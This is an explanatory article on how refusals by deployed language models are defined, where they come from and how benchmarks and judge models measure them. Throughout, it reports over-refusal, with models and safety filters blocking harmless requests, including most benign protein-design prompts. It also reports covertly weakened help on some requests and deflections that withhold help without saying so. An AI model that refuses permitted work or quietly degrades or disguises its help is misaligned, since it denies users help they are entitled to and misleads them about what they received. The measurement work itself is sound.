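# Refusal in deployed language models: when a model declines instead of helping or deceiving, and how this is measured

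## What a refusal is and which part of the system issues it

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deploy these models as assistants, which people use through a chat application or developers access from their own software through an application programming interface (API). A refusal is a reply that does not provide what the user asked for and makes this clear. The term also covers blocks by the software around the model, which can stop a request before the model writes anything. Model developers want some refusals, such as when a user asks for a nerve agent recipe. They consider others faults, because refusing a harmless request denies the user help and protects nobody.

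Refusals are hard to count because several other kinds of reply also fail to give users what they asked for, and more than one part of the system can turn a request down.

### Six replies to one question

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a user who asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, working on a school project, or trying to build explosives, and the question reads the same in every case. OpenAI calls such questions dual-use. An assistant could reply in at least six ways. In the samples below, X stands for the correct figure and Y for a wrong one.

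| Kind of reply | Sample | What the user receives | What the user comes to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "An ordinary electric igniter needs about X joules." | The figure | The question is settled, and it is |
| Partial answer | "It depends on the composition, the igniter and how much heat escapes. I'll leave out the figures." | The explanation without the figure | Some of the answer is missing |
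| Deflection | "Fireworks make any celebration special! Keep spectators at a safe distance." | Text on the topic, but no answer | The assistant misunderstood, or has nothing more to offer |
| False answer | "An ordinary electric igniter needs about Y joules." | A wrong figure | The question is settled, and it is not |
| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know that figure." | Nothing usable | The assistant lacks the information |
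| Refusal | "I can't help with igniting fireworks." | Nothing usable | The assistant will not answer, whatever it knows |

Neither a refusal nor an admission of ignorance gives the user an answer, but a user who is refused knows that the answer may well exist, and can explain the purpose, rephrase the question or ask elsewhere. Researchers call an honest admission of ignorance abstention. If the model does have the answer, "I don't know" is false, and whether it is a lie depends on what the model believes. Deflection is the easiest of the six to overlook because it reads like cooperation.

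The wording of a reply does not reliably show whether the model refused. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree to the task and then don't do it. So they sorted replies by whether they delivered all of the task, a recognisable part of it, or none of it. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. In 77% they returned a message that did not comply, and in the remaining 2% an error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. The 77% is a broader category than refusal in the sense used here. About a tenth of those messages contained no phrase that directly turned the request down, so some may have been deflections.

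### The trained model, the system prompt and the outside classifier

The first source of refusals is the model's own training. A developer begins by training the model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue almost any request, dangerous or not. In a second phase, post-training, the developer has the model write many replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If the scoring favours "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" after dangerous prompts, the model learns to write such sentences. OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt seemed. With GPT-5 it moved to safe completion, a method that rewards the most helpful reply within safety limits. Under either method, the model generates a refusal as text, like any other reply.

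The system prompt adds instructions on top of this training. The company or the app's developer places this text before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic publishes the system prompts it uses in the chat application for Claude, its family of models. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs the model to help by default and to decline only where helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. It also rules out giving information for making weapons or harmful substances, with extra caution around explosives. The firework question falls somewhere between those two instructions. A developer who reaches the same model through the API writes a different system prompt or none, so one model can answer the question in one product and decline it in another. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the chat application's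 safety instructions than through the API without a system prompt.

The system prompt strongly affects how often some models refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 36 questions about protein design to five models under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied with the prompt by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points for the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, but by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models. The sample is small, but the contrast fits another result. When replies in the main test were classified by the reason for refusing, 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models were labelled "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign of a few stock refusal texts rather than case-by-case reasoning by the models. They attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models more to the route through which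 requests reach the models than to the models themselves.

That route can include classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into categories. Here they check the user's request, or the reply as it appears, for prohibited content. When a classifier finds a match, it stops the exchange, producing a filter refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the block can come before any output, leaving the reply empty, or partway through, in which case the developer should discard the fragment. The block usually comes with the name of a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", but the field for this name can be blank. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security work and research in life science and machine learning can trigger these classifiers.

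Classifiers can account for a large share of what look like a model's refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models and used the technical data in each response to identify which layer had acted. For Claude Opus 5, an input classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790, so the classifier produced 50.1% of the refusals. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 were labelled harmless in the test sets. The input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 146 prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input-classifier blocks. Filters on finished output acted only four times in the whole run.

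In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found a more lopsided split when they gave models biological research tasks to carry out. On routine tasks adapted from published studies, OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 in 40% of attempts, and the model itself declined in 4%. The model might also have declined some of the attempts the filter blocked, but nobody can observe what it would have done with them.

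### Why the user often cannot tell

A developer can sometimes tell from the raw response which layer issued a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms. A classifier block arrives as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", a request that fails input or copyright checks returns an error code, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. But in June 2026 Anthropic told developers that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both appeared under the "refusal" code. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, often signals a refusal with the error message "Content Exists Risk". *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) records that the error type is "invalid request", even when the request is correctly formatted.

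People using a finished app rarely see these codes. They see whatever message the developer chose to display, and Anthropic encourages developers to write a friendly one. The codes also don't show whether a refusal came from the model's training or from the system prompt, since both act through the text the model writes. Someone who reads "I can't help with igniting fireworks" cannot tell whether the model would have said the same under a different system prompt.

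Rerouting adds a complication, because the user may receive a full answer from a different model. The Opus 5 system prompt includes a passage for users who selected the more capable Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 but got a reply from Opus 5 because a safeguard had redirected the query. The API identifies the model that answered, but even professional testers have had to search for the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5 handed some science tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long, multi-step tasks, to an older model midway. The change appeared in a separate log event instead of in the response.

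For a short time Anthropic also used a safeguard without telling users when it was applied. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the documentation that accompanied Fable 5 in June 2026. On requests about building advanced language models, Anthropic would make the model less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Such a reply is not a refusal, because the user receives weaker help and takes it for the model's best. Anthropic reversed course after an outcry from researchers, and Willison relayed its apology the next day. Flagged requests would now go visibly to another model, and the API would return a reason.

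### Rates, judges and agreement

Researchers measure refusal with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. The refusal rate is the share of replies that count as refusals. It depends on the model, the prompts and how the model is accessed. Weidener and colleagues recorded rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models on RefusalBench, a set of 141 prompts about protein design.

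To decide which of thousands of replies count as refusals, researchers usually use a judge model, a second language model that labels the output of the first. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a simple judge that answers yes or no when asked whether a text is a refusal. The researchers sampled two answers for each text and counted a refusal if either was yes. They also instructed the judge to treat empty or garbled output as a refusal, which can count a technical failure as a decision to decline. Judge models can also refuse. The one that Li and colleagues used declined to classify 0.5% of the replies.

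To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers compare its labels with those of people. Raw agreement can mislead. If 95 of 100 replies are refusals, a judge that labels everything a refusal agrees with the people 95% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

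A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from people who defend computer systems, an automatic labeller matched the human labels 80% of the time. It marked half of all replies as refusals. Marking half at random would match the human labels 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The judge used by Li and colleagues reached 95% agreement on 100 replies. Most of those replies were non-compliant, so chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, and kappa is 0.857.

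### Two errors that one rate cannot show

A model can err by helping with a request it should refuse or by refusing one it should answer, which is called over-refusal. The overall refusal rate does not show how often a model makes either error. On a benchmark with 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, a model that gets every request right and one that gets every request wrong both have a refusal rate of 50%. Testing only on harmful requests would miss over-refusal, since, as OpenAI concedes, a model can be safe if it refuses everything. Anthropic accordingly reports separately how often Opus 5's replies to harmful requests were harmless and how often it refused benign requests.

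Ordinary capability tests can hide over-refusal because many of them score a refusal as a wrong answer. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, gave models 600 logic puzzles concealed in fictional letters, receipts and logbooks. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. With each block counted as a failure, the model averaged 0.023 out of 1 across all 600 for recovering the facts of the puzzle, but it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered. The low average therefore measures the filter and is almost useless as a measure of the model's skill at puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, answered all 600.

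Wintermute and colleagues designed their benchmark to detect both errors. It contains 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that can be identified as a toxin from the attached file. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. These rates are imperfect measures of error because a model that accepts a hazardous task may have failed to spot the hazard, and Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal system would accept every routine task. They think the right amount of caution depends on who is using the system and what other safeguards are in place.

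## How a reply is labelled a refusal

To calculate a refusal rate, researchers first have to label every reply. They can search for stock phrases, run a trained classifier, ask one or more judge models, or read the replies themselves. All of these methods recognise a flat "I can't help with that", but they differ on replies that hedge, announce a refusal and then help, or answer an easier question than the one the user asked. The rate also depends on which labels count as refusals. In one large set of replies about protein design, it is 30.2% under one definition and 47.3% under another.

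### Stock phrases

The cheapest method is a program that searches the reply, or sometimes only its opening, for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry, but". If it finds one, it labels the reply a refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a collection of replies from 26 models to toxic prompts and to harmless but sensitive ones, uses this method. The same text always gets the same label, so anyone can reproduce the count. The lab also keeps the raw replies so that others can grade them again with a judge model.

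Searching replies for listed phrases misses some refusals and counts some helpful replies as refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* includes a question from someone caught driving drunk who wants to avoid a conviction. GPT-4 answered that it can't support breaking the law, then suggested hiring a lawyer and checking whether the arrest was lawful and the breathalyser properly maintained. A program looking for "I can't" would count that as a refusal, although the user received usable advice. The dataset has separate labels for whether each reply is harmful and which of six kinds of action the model took.

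Searching for refusal phrases fails to detect when a model withholds something without saying so. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, describes replies that give general information of no practical use and contain no phrase like "I'm sorry, I cannot". A phrase search counts these replies as answers. It also counts a reply as an answer when the model has replaced the task with an easier one, because the search doesn't involve comparing the reply with the request.

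*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested phrase matching on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests resemble unsafe ones. Three people labelled the replies. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time (kappa 0.80).

Weidener and colleagues got a better result with a program that scans the first 600 characters of a reply and counts empty or blocked output as a refusal. On a sample of 150 protein-design cases, the program and their panel of judge models agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the model had refused (kappa 0.941). All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program missed, so its errors lowered the refusal count. The higher score doesn't show that this program is better, because its labels were checked against those of other models instead of people, and many refusals in that dataset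 probably follow a few stock texts, which are easy to match.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise a refusal that contains no stock phrase. WildGuard, a language model trained to moderate conversations, takes the request and the reply as input and labels whether the reply is a refusal. In the XSTest comparison, its labels matched the unanimous human labels 96.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93.

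That figure leaves out the hardest cases. Across all 450 replies, WildGuard's agreement with the majority human label falls to 89.5%. The human annotators split on about 11% of the replies. In one of these, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend likes. In another, the model claimed that as an AI it couldn't give specific advice on bed bugs, then offered general information. WildGuard labelled both as refusals. The first is an ordinary clarifying question, and counting it as a refusal makes a model look more restrictive than it is.

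Classifiers also agree with one another more on refusal than on compliance. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three classifiers matched the main refusal detector on 94.3% to 95.0% of 3,498 replies to harmless queries. They matched the main compliance classifier on only 84.8% to 91.2% of 467 replies to harmful queries when judging whether the replies had complied. The two comparisons use different replies and different reference classifiers, so the gap alone is weak evidence, but studies of judge models find it too.

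### Judge models

A judge model follows written instructions, called a rubric. It usually reads the prompt and the reply and returns a label, sometimes with a reason. The judge in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) returns true or false, with a quotation or short explanation as evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) adds a third label for unusable output and does not tell the judge which model wrote the reply.

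Rubrics differ on contested cases. Both of those studies count a reply that offers only a safe alternative as a refusal. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), some replies pointed out that an activity was illegal and suggested legal methods without refusing outright. These acceptable replies were labelled "no" for refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and labels a clarifying question "ambiguous". Ambiguous replies stay in the total, so they lower both the refusal rate and the compliance rate.

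*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a more detailed scheme. The labeller records whether the model gave any of the requested content before declining, and separately whether the whole reply delivers nothing, a substitute, part of the request or all of it. The scheme can identify replies that announce a refusal but then help, and replies that substitute an easier task.

Model judges come close to human labels when they decide only whether a reply is a refusal. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had two people label 185 replies to harmful requests and then settled the differences. Of the two judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with the final refusal label on 182 replies and Qwen3.8 Flash on 183. On whether the reply contained useful harmful content, they agreed with the final label on 178 and 177. Few of the replies were harmful, so chance agreement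 on this second label was high. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.921 and 0.946 for refusal, but 0.780 and 0.755 for harmful content.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared how two judges labelled replies from 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. One judge put harmful compliance by Llama 3.1 8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mainly on replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning before the answer. Human labels for 50 disputed replies reportedly matched one judge's in 47 cases and the other's in 41. These figures can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, so the check doesn't establish which judge was better.

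Deflections are also hard to label. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to label replies as complied, refused or deflected. On a sample of 300 replies, two human annotators had a kappa of 0.95 with each other but only 0.60 and 0.63 with Claude. The annotators and Claude agreed almost exactly on refusals, and most of their disagreements were over replies that Claude labelled as deflected and the annotators labelled as complied. Claude also declined to label some replies, which then went to a second model and, where necessary, to the researchers.

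Agreement between human reviewers and the judge can also depend on language. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers of Indian languages each reviewed 320 of the judge's labels in their language. The study reports kappas between 0.85 and 0.91, except in Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts produced 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so the low score is due more to those prompts than to a general failure in the language.

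### Panels of judges

A panel combines the labels of several judge models. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets for malicious code, describes the usual design: judges from different companies, a voting rule such as three out of five, and a published measure of agreement between them. Using judges from several companies reduces the bias that can arise when a model judges text similar to its own.

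Weidener and colleagues used three models as judges, one each from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21. When they later added an NVIDIA model to the test, they gave its replies to a separate panel of two so that no judge rated a model from its own company. Each judge placed a reply on a five-level scale. The reply received the most common label, or the most restrictive one if all three judges chose different labels. The panel labelled 13,389 replies.

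| Level | What the reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Does the task without restrictions | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance | Does the task with caveats and leaves out important parts | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal | Deflects, or does a changed or narrower task | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | Openly declines or explains why it won't take part | 29.1% |
| Non-responsive | Is off topic, cut off or empty for reasons unrelated to safety | 1.3% |

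The refusal rate depends on which categories count as refusals. Direct refusals alone make up 29.1%. Adding indirect refusals gives 30.2%, the headline figure in the paper's results section. Adding non-responsive replies raises it to 31.5%, and adding partial compliance raises it to 47.3%. The 29.1% figure is the best estimate of how often the system openly declined, because an indirect refusal can leave the user unaware that the model has changed the task. The 47.3% figure is closer to how often a researcher did not get everything they asked for.

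The paper defines its headline measure inconsistently. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive replies, which comes to 30.4%. A supplementary note gives a third definition for the main test, which counts indirect refusals as well. The overall rates are close because indirect refusals and non-responsive replies are both rare, but the choice of definition can matter for a single model. On the highest-risk prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of the time by the results section's definition and 31.0% by the methods section's.

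The three judges usually agreed, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.887. This measure resembles kappa but works for more than two labellers, and here it counts a disagreement between neighbouring levels as smaller than one between distant levels. Each judge gave a different label to 257 of the 12,684 replies (2.0%). Weidener and colleagues argue that these cases don't affect the refusal rate, because 256 of them ended up labelled as indirect refusals, direct refusals or non-responsive replies.

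However, the tie-breaking rule guarantees that result. Only two of the five levels are forms of compliance, so three different labels must include at least one of the other three, which the rule then selects. A reply that the judges labelled full compliance, partial compliance and indirect refusal would be recorded as a refusal. The 256 cases therefore don't show that the judges agreed the model had refused, although errors in 2.0% of the labels could shift the overall rate by only about two points.

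A faulty judge can reverse the apparent effect of an instruction. Weidener and colleagues replaced two unavailable judges for their test of alternative system prompts. One replacement, Palmyra X5 from the company Writer, labelled 58.1% of the replies it judged as non-responsive, compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two judges. The affected replies turned out to be long technical answers. When non-responsive replies were counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% without a system prompt and 77.2% with one telling it to refuse when in doubt, so the instruction appeared to make the model less cautious. Without the non-responsive label, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, and the instruction had the expected effect. The tie rule probably made the fault worse, since it ranked non-responsive as the most restrictive label.

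### Human coding

A human coder can read the request and the reply together, notice when the model has answered an easier question than the one asked, and apply the same rubric as a judge model. But people also disagree on borderline replies. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models help with breaches of research integrity, three annotators labelled 997 replies and agreed unanimously on 88.3%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more labellers, was 0.878. Agreement was lowest on prompts that disguised what the user wanted.

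Two judge models in the same study agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 replies, with a kappa of 0.942. They were more consistent with each other than the people were, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, which would count as agreement.

Replies are harder for people to label on some test sets than on others. The two coders who checked the judge for Li and colleagues agreed on all 100 replies about whether the model had complied fully, partially or not at all. On XSTest, annotators disagreed about roughly one reply in nine. Many of its prompts look dangerous but are harmless, and these drew more replies that mixed objections, questions and help. A high kappa on plainly harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a labelling method will work on ordinary ones.

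Some replies contain no text, so they cannot be labelled by reading them. Weidener and colleagues recorded replies blocked by Amazon's content filter as direct refusals without sending them to the judges. Zhou and colleagues treated 18 empty replies from Gemini, only two of which the provider had blocked, as missing data. Dropping every empty reply keeps technical failures out of the refusal count but also leaves out replies blocked by filters, so researchers need the error codes to tell the two apart.

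### Sessions, sampling and system prompts

Test conditions can change a model's replies before anyone labels them. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) examined how often models answer when they should ask for clarification, defer or decline. Gupta gave 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts to four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, under two system prompts. A rule-based program sorted the 3,200 replies into nine categories. The models answered inappropriately in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a cluster of refusals on ambiguous prompts.

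That run of refusals came from the design of the test, which put all the prompts in a single thread. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so one refusal can make another more likely, even if the model would have answered the next prompt in a new thread. When Gupta gave every prompt a fresh session and repeated the test three times, the run of refusals disappeared, but the high rates of over-compliance remained. Carry-over between requests may still matter to people who ask many questions in one conversation, but it doesn't show how a model responds to an ambiguous prompt on its own.

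Chance affects replies even in a fresh session. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. At zero, the model always takes the most likely option, and at higher values it chooses less likely ones more often. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, which gave 20 replies per prompt from each model. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

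Larsen measures a prompt's stability as the share of its replies that have the most common label:

stability = replies with the most common label / all replies to the prompt

One request for a copyrighted passage received ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its stability was 10/20, or 0.5. A test with one reply per prompt could have recorded any of the three labels. Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable, while replies to requests about self-harm almost always received the same label.

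Some of this variation came from judge error, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5's label changed at temperature 0. The four models are much smaller than the leading deployed systems, so the percentages may not apply to those systems.

Sampling several replies to each prompt reduces the effect of chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the label from a single reply matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

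Researchers also need a rule for combining the trials. Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times at temperature 0.7 and used the most common label to classify it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* counts a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight trials. Suppose a model complies with a certain request one time in ten, independently each time. The most common label will almost always be refusal, but the chance of at least one compliant reply in eight is:

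1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

The same model would usually count as refusing under the first rule and as answering under the second. The first rule describes the typical reply, while the second suits a study of what a persistent user could get.

In the test by Weidener and colleagues, the instruction to refuse when in doubt accounted for most of the large effect that system prompts had on some models. Amazon Nova Pro refused 86.7% of requests with that instruction and none under the other three alternative prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly refused more of the benign requests when the prompt identified the user as a credentialed researcher (61.7%) than under the original system prompt (41.7%), although each figure rests on only 60 replies. In Gupta's study, an instruction about asking for clarification reduced over-compliance in only one of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini.

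The maximum length set for a reply can also affect whether it is labelled a refusal. Zhou and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, cut off 10.0% of replies. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off only 0.8% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a reply opens with a refusal and the limit cuts off the help that would have followed, every labelling method will record a refusal, even though the full reply would not have supported that label.

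## Refusing often and refusing selectively

To test whether a model declines the right requests, researchers need one set of prompts that it should refuse and another that it should answer. The two sets should differ in how dangerous the requests are, but otherwise be as similar as possible. Researchers also have to decide which requests belong in each set, and experts may disagree about how to classify requests related to research that could do both good and harm.

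### XSTest and OR-Bench

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, and Weidener and colleagues call it the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts in ten categories, all handwritten to sound alarming. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Another 200 prompts are unsafe requests that resemble the harmless ones. A model that merely reacts to the word "kill" will refuse both kinds.

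XSTest no longer separates the leading models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* dataset contains 36,450 replies, one from each of 81 models to every prompt. The lab marks the test as saturated, which usually means that too many models score near the top. The prompts have also been public for three years, so some models may have been trained on them.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built OR-Bench on a larger scale. Harmless prompts that still trigger refusals are hard to write by hand, so the researchers automated the work by rewriting toxic prompts into safe ones that still look suspicious. OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 that were difficult even for the best models. It also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

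The researchers tested 32 models from eight families and found that models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. One could conclude that a developer who makes a model more cautious to stop dangerous requests has to accept more refusals of harmless ones.

Newer results show the same tendency, but they also show that developers aren't limited to raising or lowering refusals of all requests together. Weidener and colleagues published refusal rates for 19 models on requests at different levels of risk. Models that refused more of the riskiest requests also tended to refuse more of the safest, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused 81.7% of the riskiest requests and only 3.0% of the safest, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 95.3% of the riskiest and 91.5% of the safest.

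### The same task at three levels of risk

A harmless prompt and a toxic one can differ in topic and wording as well as in danger, so a model may tell them apart by surface cues. Weidener and colleagues tried to remove those cues from RefusalBench. They wrote 47 matched triples of prompts, each setting the same protein-design task for three targets. One target is benign, one is borderline, and one is in the highest-risk tier, which they call dual-use. Fixed rules based on official lists and database labels determine the tier, so nobody had to judge the risk of each prompt. They also checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between tiers and that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier.

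The match is close but not exact. In the paper's sample triple, the versions also name different software and set different performance targets. Such differences matter less over 47 triples, unless they consistently favour one tier.

Each of the 19 models received all 141 prompts five times, with a short system prompt that described it as a helpful research assistant and did not mention safety. Each model therefore gave 235 replies in each tier. Five replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the 235 replies carry less information than replies to 235 different prompts would.

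A separate set of 15 control prompts tests whether a model refuses plainly dangerous requests. Each prompt asks for practical help towards an explicitly harmful goal and gives no defensive or medical purpose. Weidener and colleagues keep the prompts private and expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the time. The table gives the share of replies in which each model refused, counting both direct and indirect refusals in the three main tiers.

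| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All three tiers | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
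| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 10.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 48.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 89.3% |
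| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The control prompts show that models can have low overall refusal rates for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 7.8% of the main prompts and 96.0% of the control prompts, so it can recognise a dangerous request and mostly judged the main prompts acceptable. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.4% of the main prompts and only one of 75 attempts at the control prompts, so its low rate probably has little to do with judging risk.

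The results by tier also show that GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts slightly more often than borderline ones, which isn't visible in its overall refusal rate. Something other than the target's official risk level led it to refuse in those two tiers.

### Youden's J

To put selectivity into one number, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests:

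J = refusal rate on requests the model should refuse − refusal rate on requests it should answer

A model that gets every request right has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that answers everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. So does a model that refuses at random, at any rate. J is negative when a model refuses more of the requests it should answer. Taking the dual-use tier as the requests to refuse and the benign tier as the requests to answer gives:

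- Grok 4.20: 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787
- Claude Opus 4.7: 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234
- Kimi K2.6: 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038

Grok has the highest J of the 19 models but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi has the highest refusal rate, but its J is close to that of a model whose refusals don't depend on the request.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had almost identical results, with J at 0.671 and 0.667, but J fell to 0.234 for Opus 4.7. Based on the majority of the five replies to each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The older versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals could not improve detection in that tier. Weidener and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.8 to their public leaderboard with a benign refusal rate of 57%, a partial return towards the earlier level, but they had to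 replace two of their three judge models for that test.

J gives the two rates equal weight, regardless of what share of requests are dangerous in use. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests to a research assistant are dangerous, and the model refuses at the rates in the table. Grok would refuse about 8 of the 10 dangerous requests and about 300 legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would refuse all 10 and about 3,200 legitimate ones. Their J values, 0.787 and 0.677, are fairly close, but an operator might strongly prefer one model to the other, depending on how much harm the two missed requests could do.

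### Which refusals count as correct

The calculation above counts every refusal in the dual-use tier as correct. This is disputable because those prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. Scientists who develop treatments have to work on dangerous targets, and a model may be right to help them. The tiers record the target's official status and don't measure how much harm a reply could do.

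One can instead compute J with the control prompts as the requests to refuse, since few people would defend answering them. This changes the result greatly for several models.

| Model | J with dual-use prompts | J with control prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.132 | 0.922 |
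| GLM-5 | 0.085 | 0.729 |
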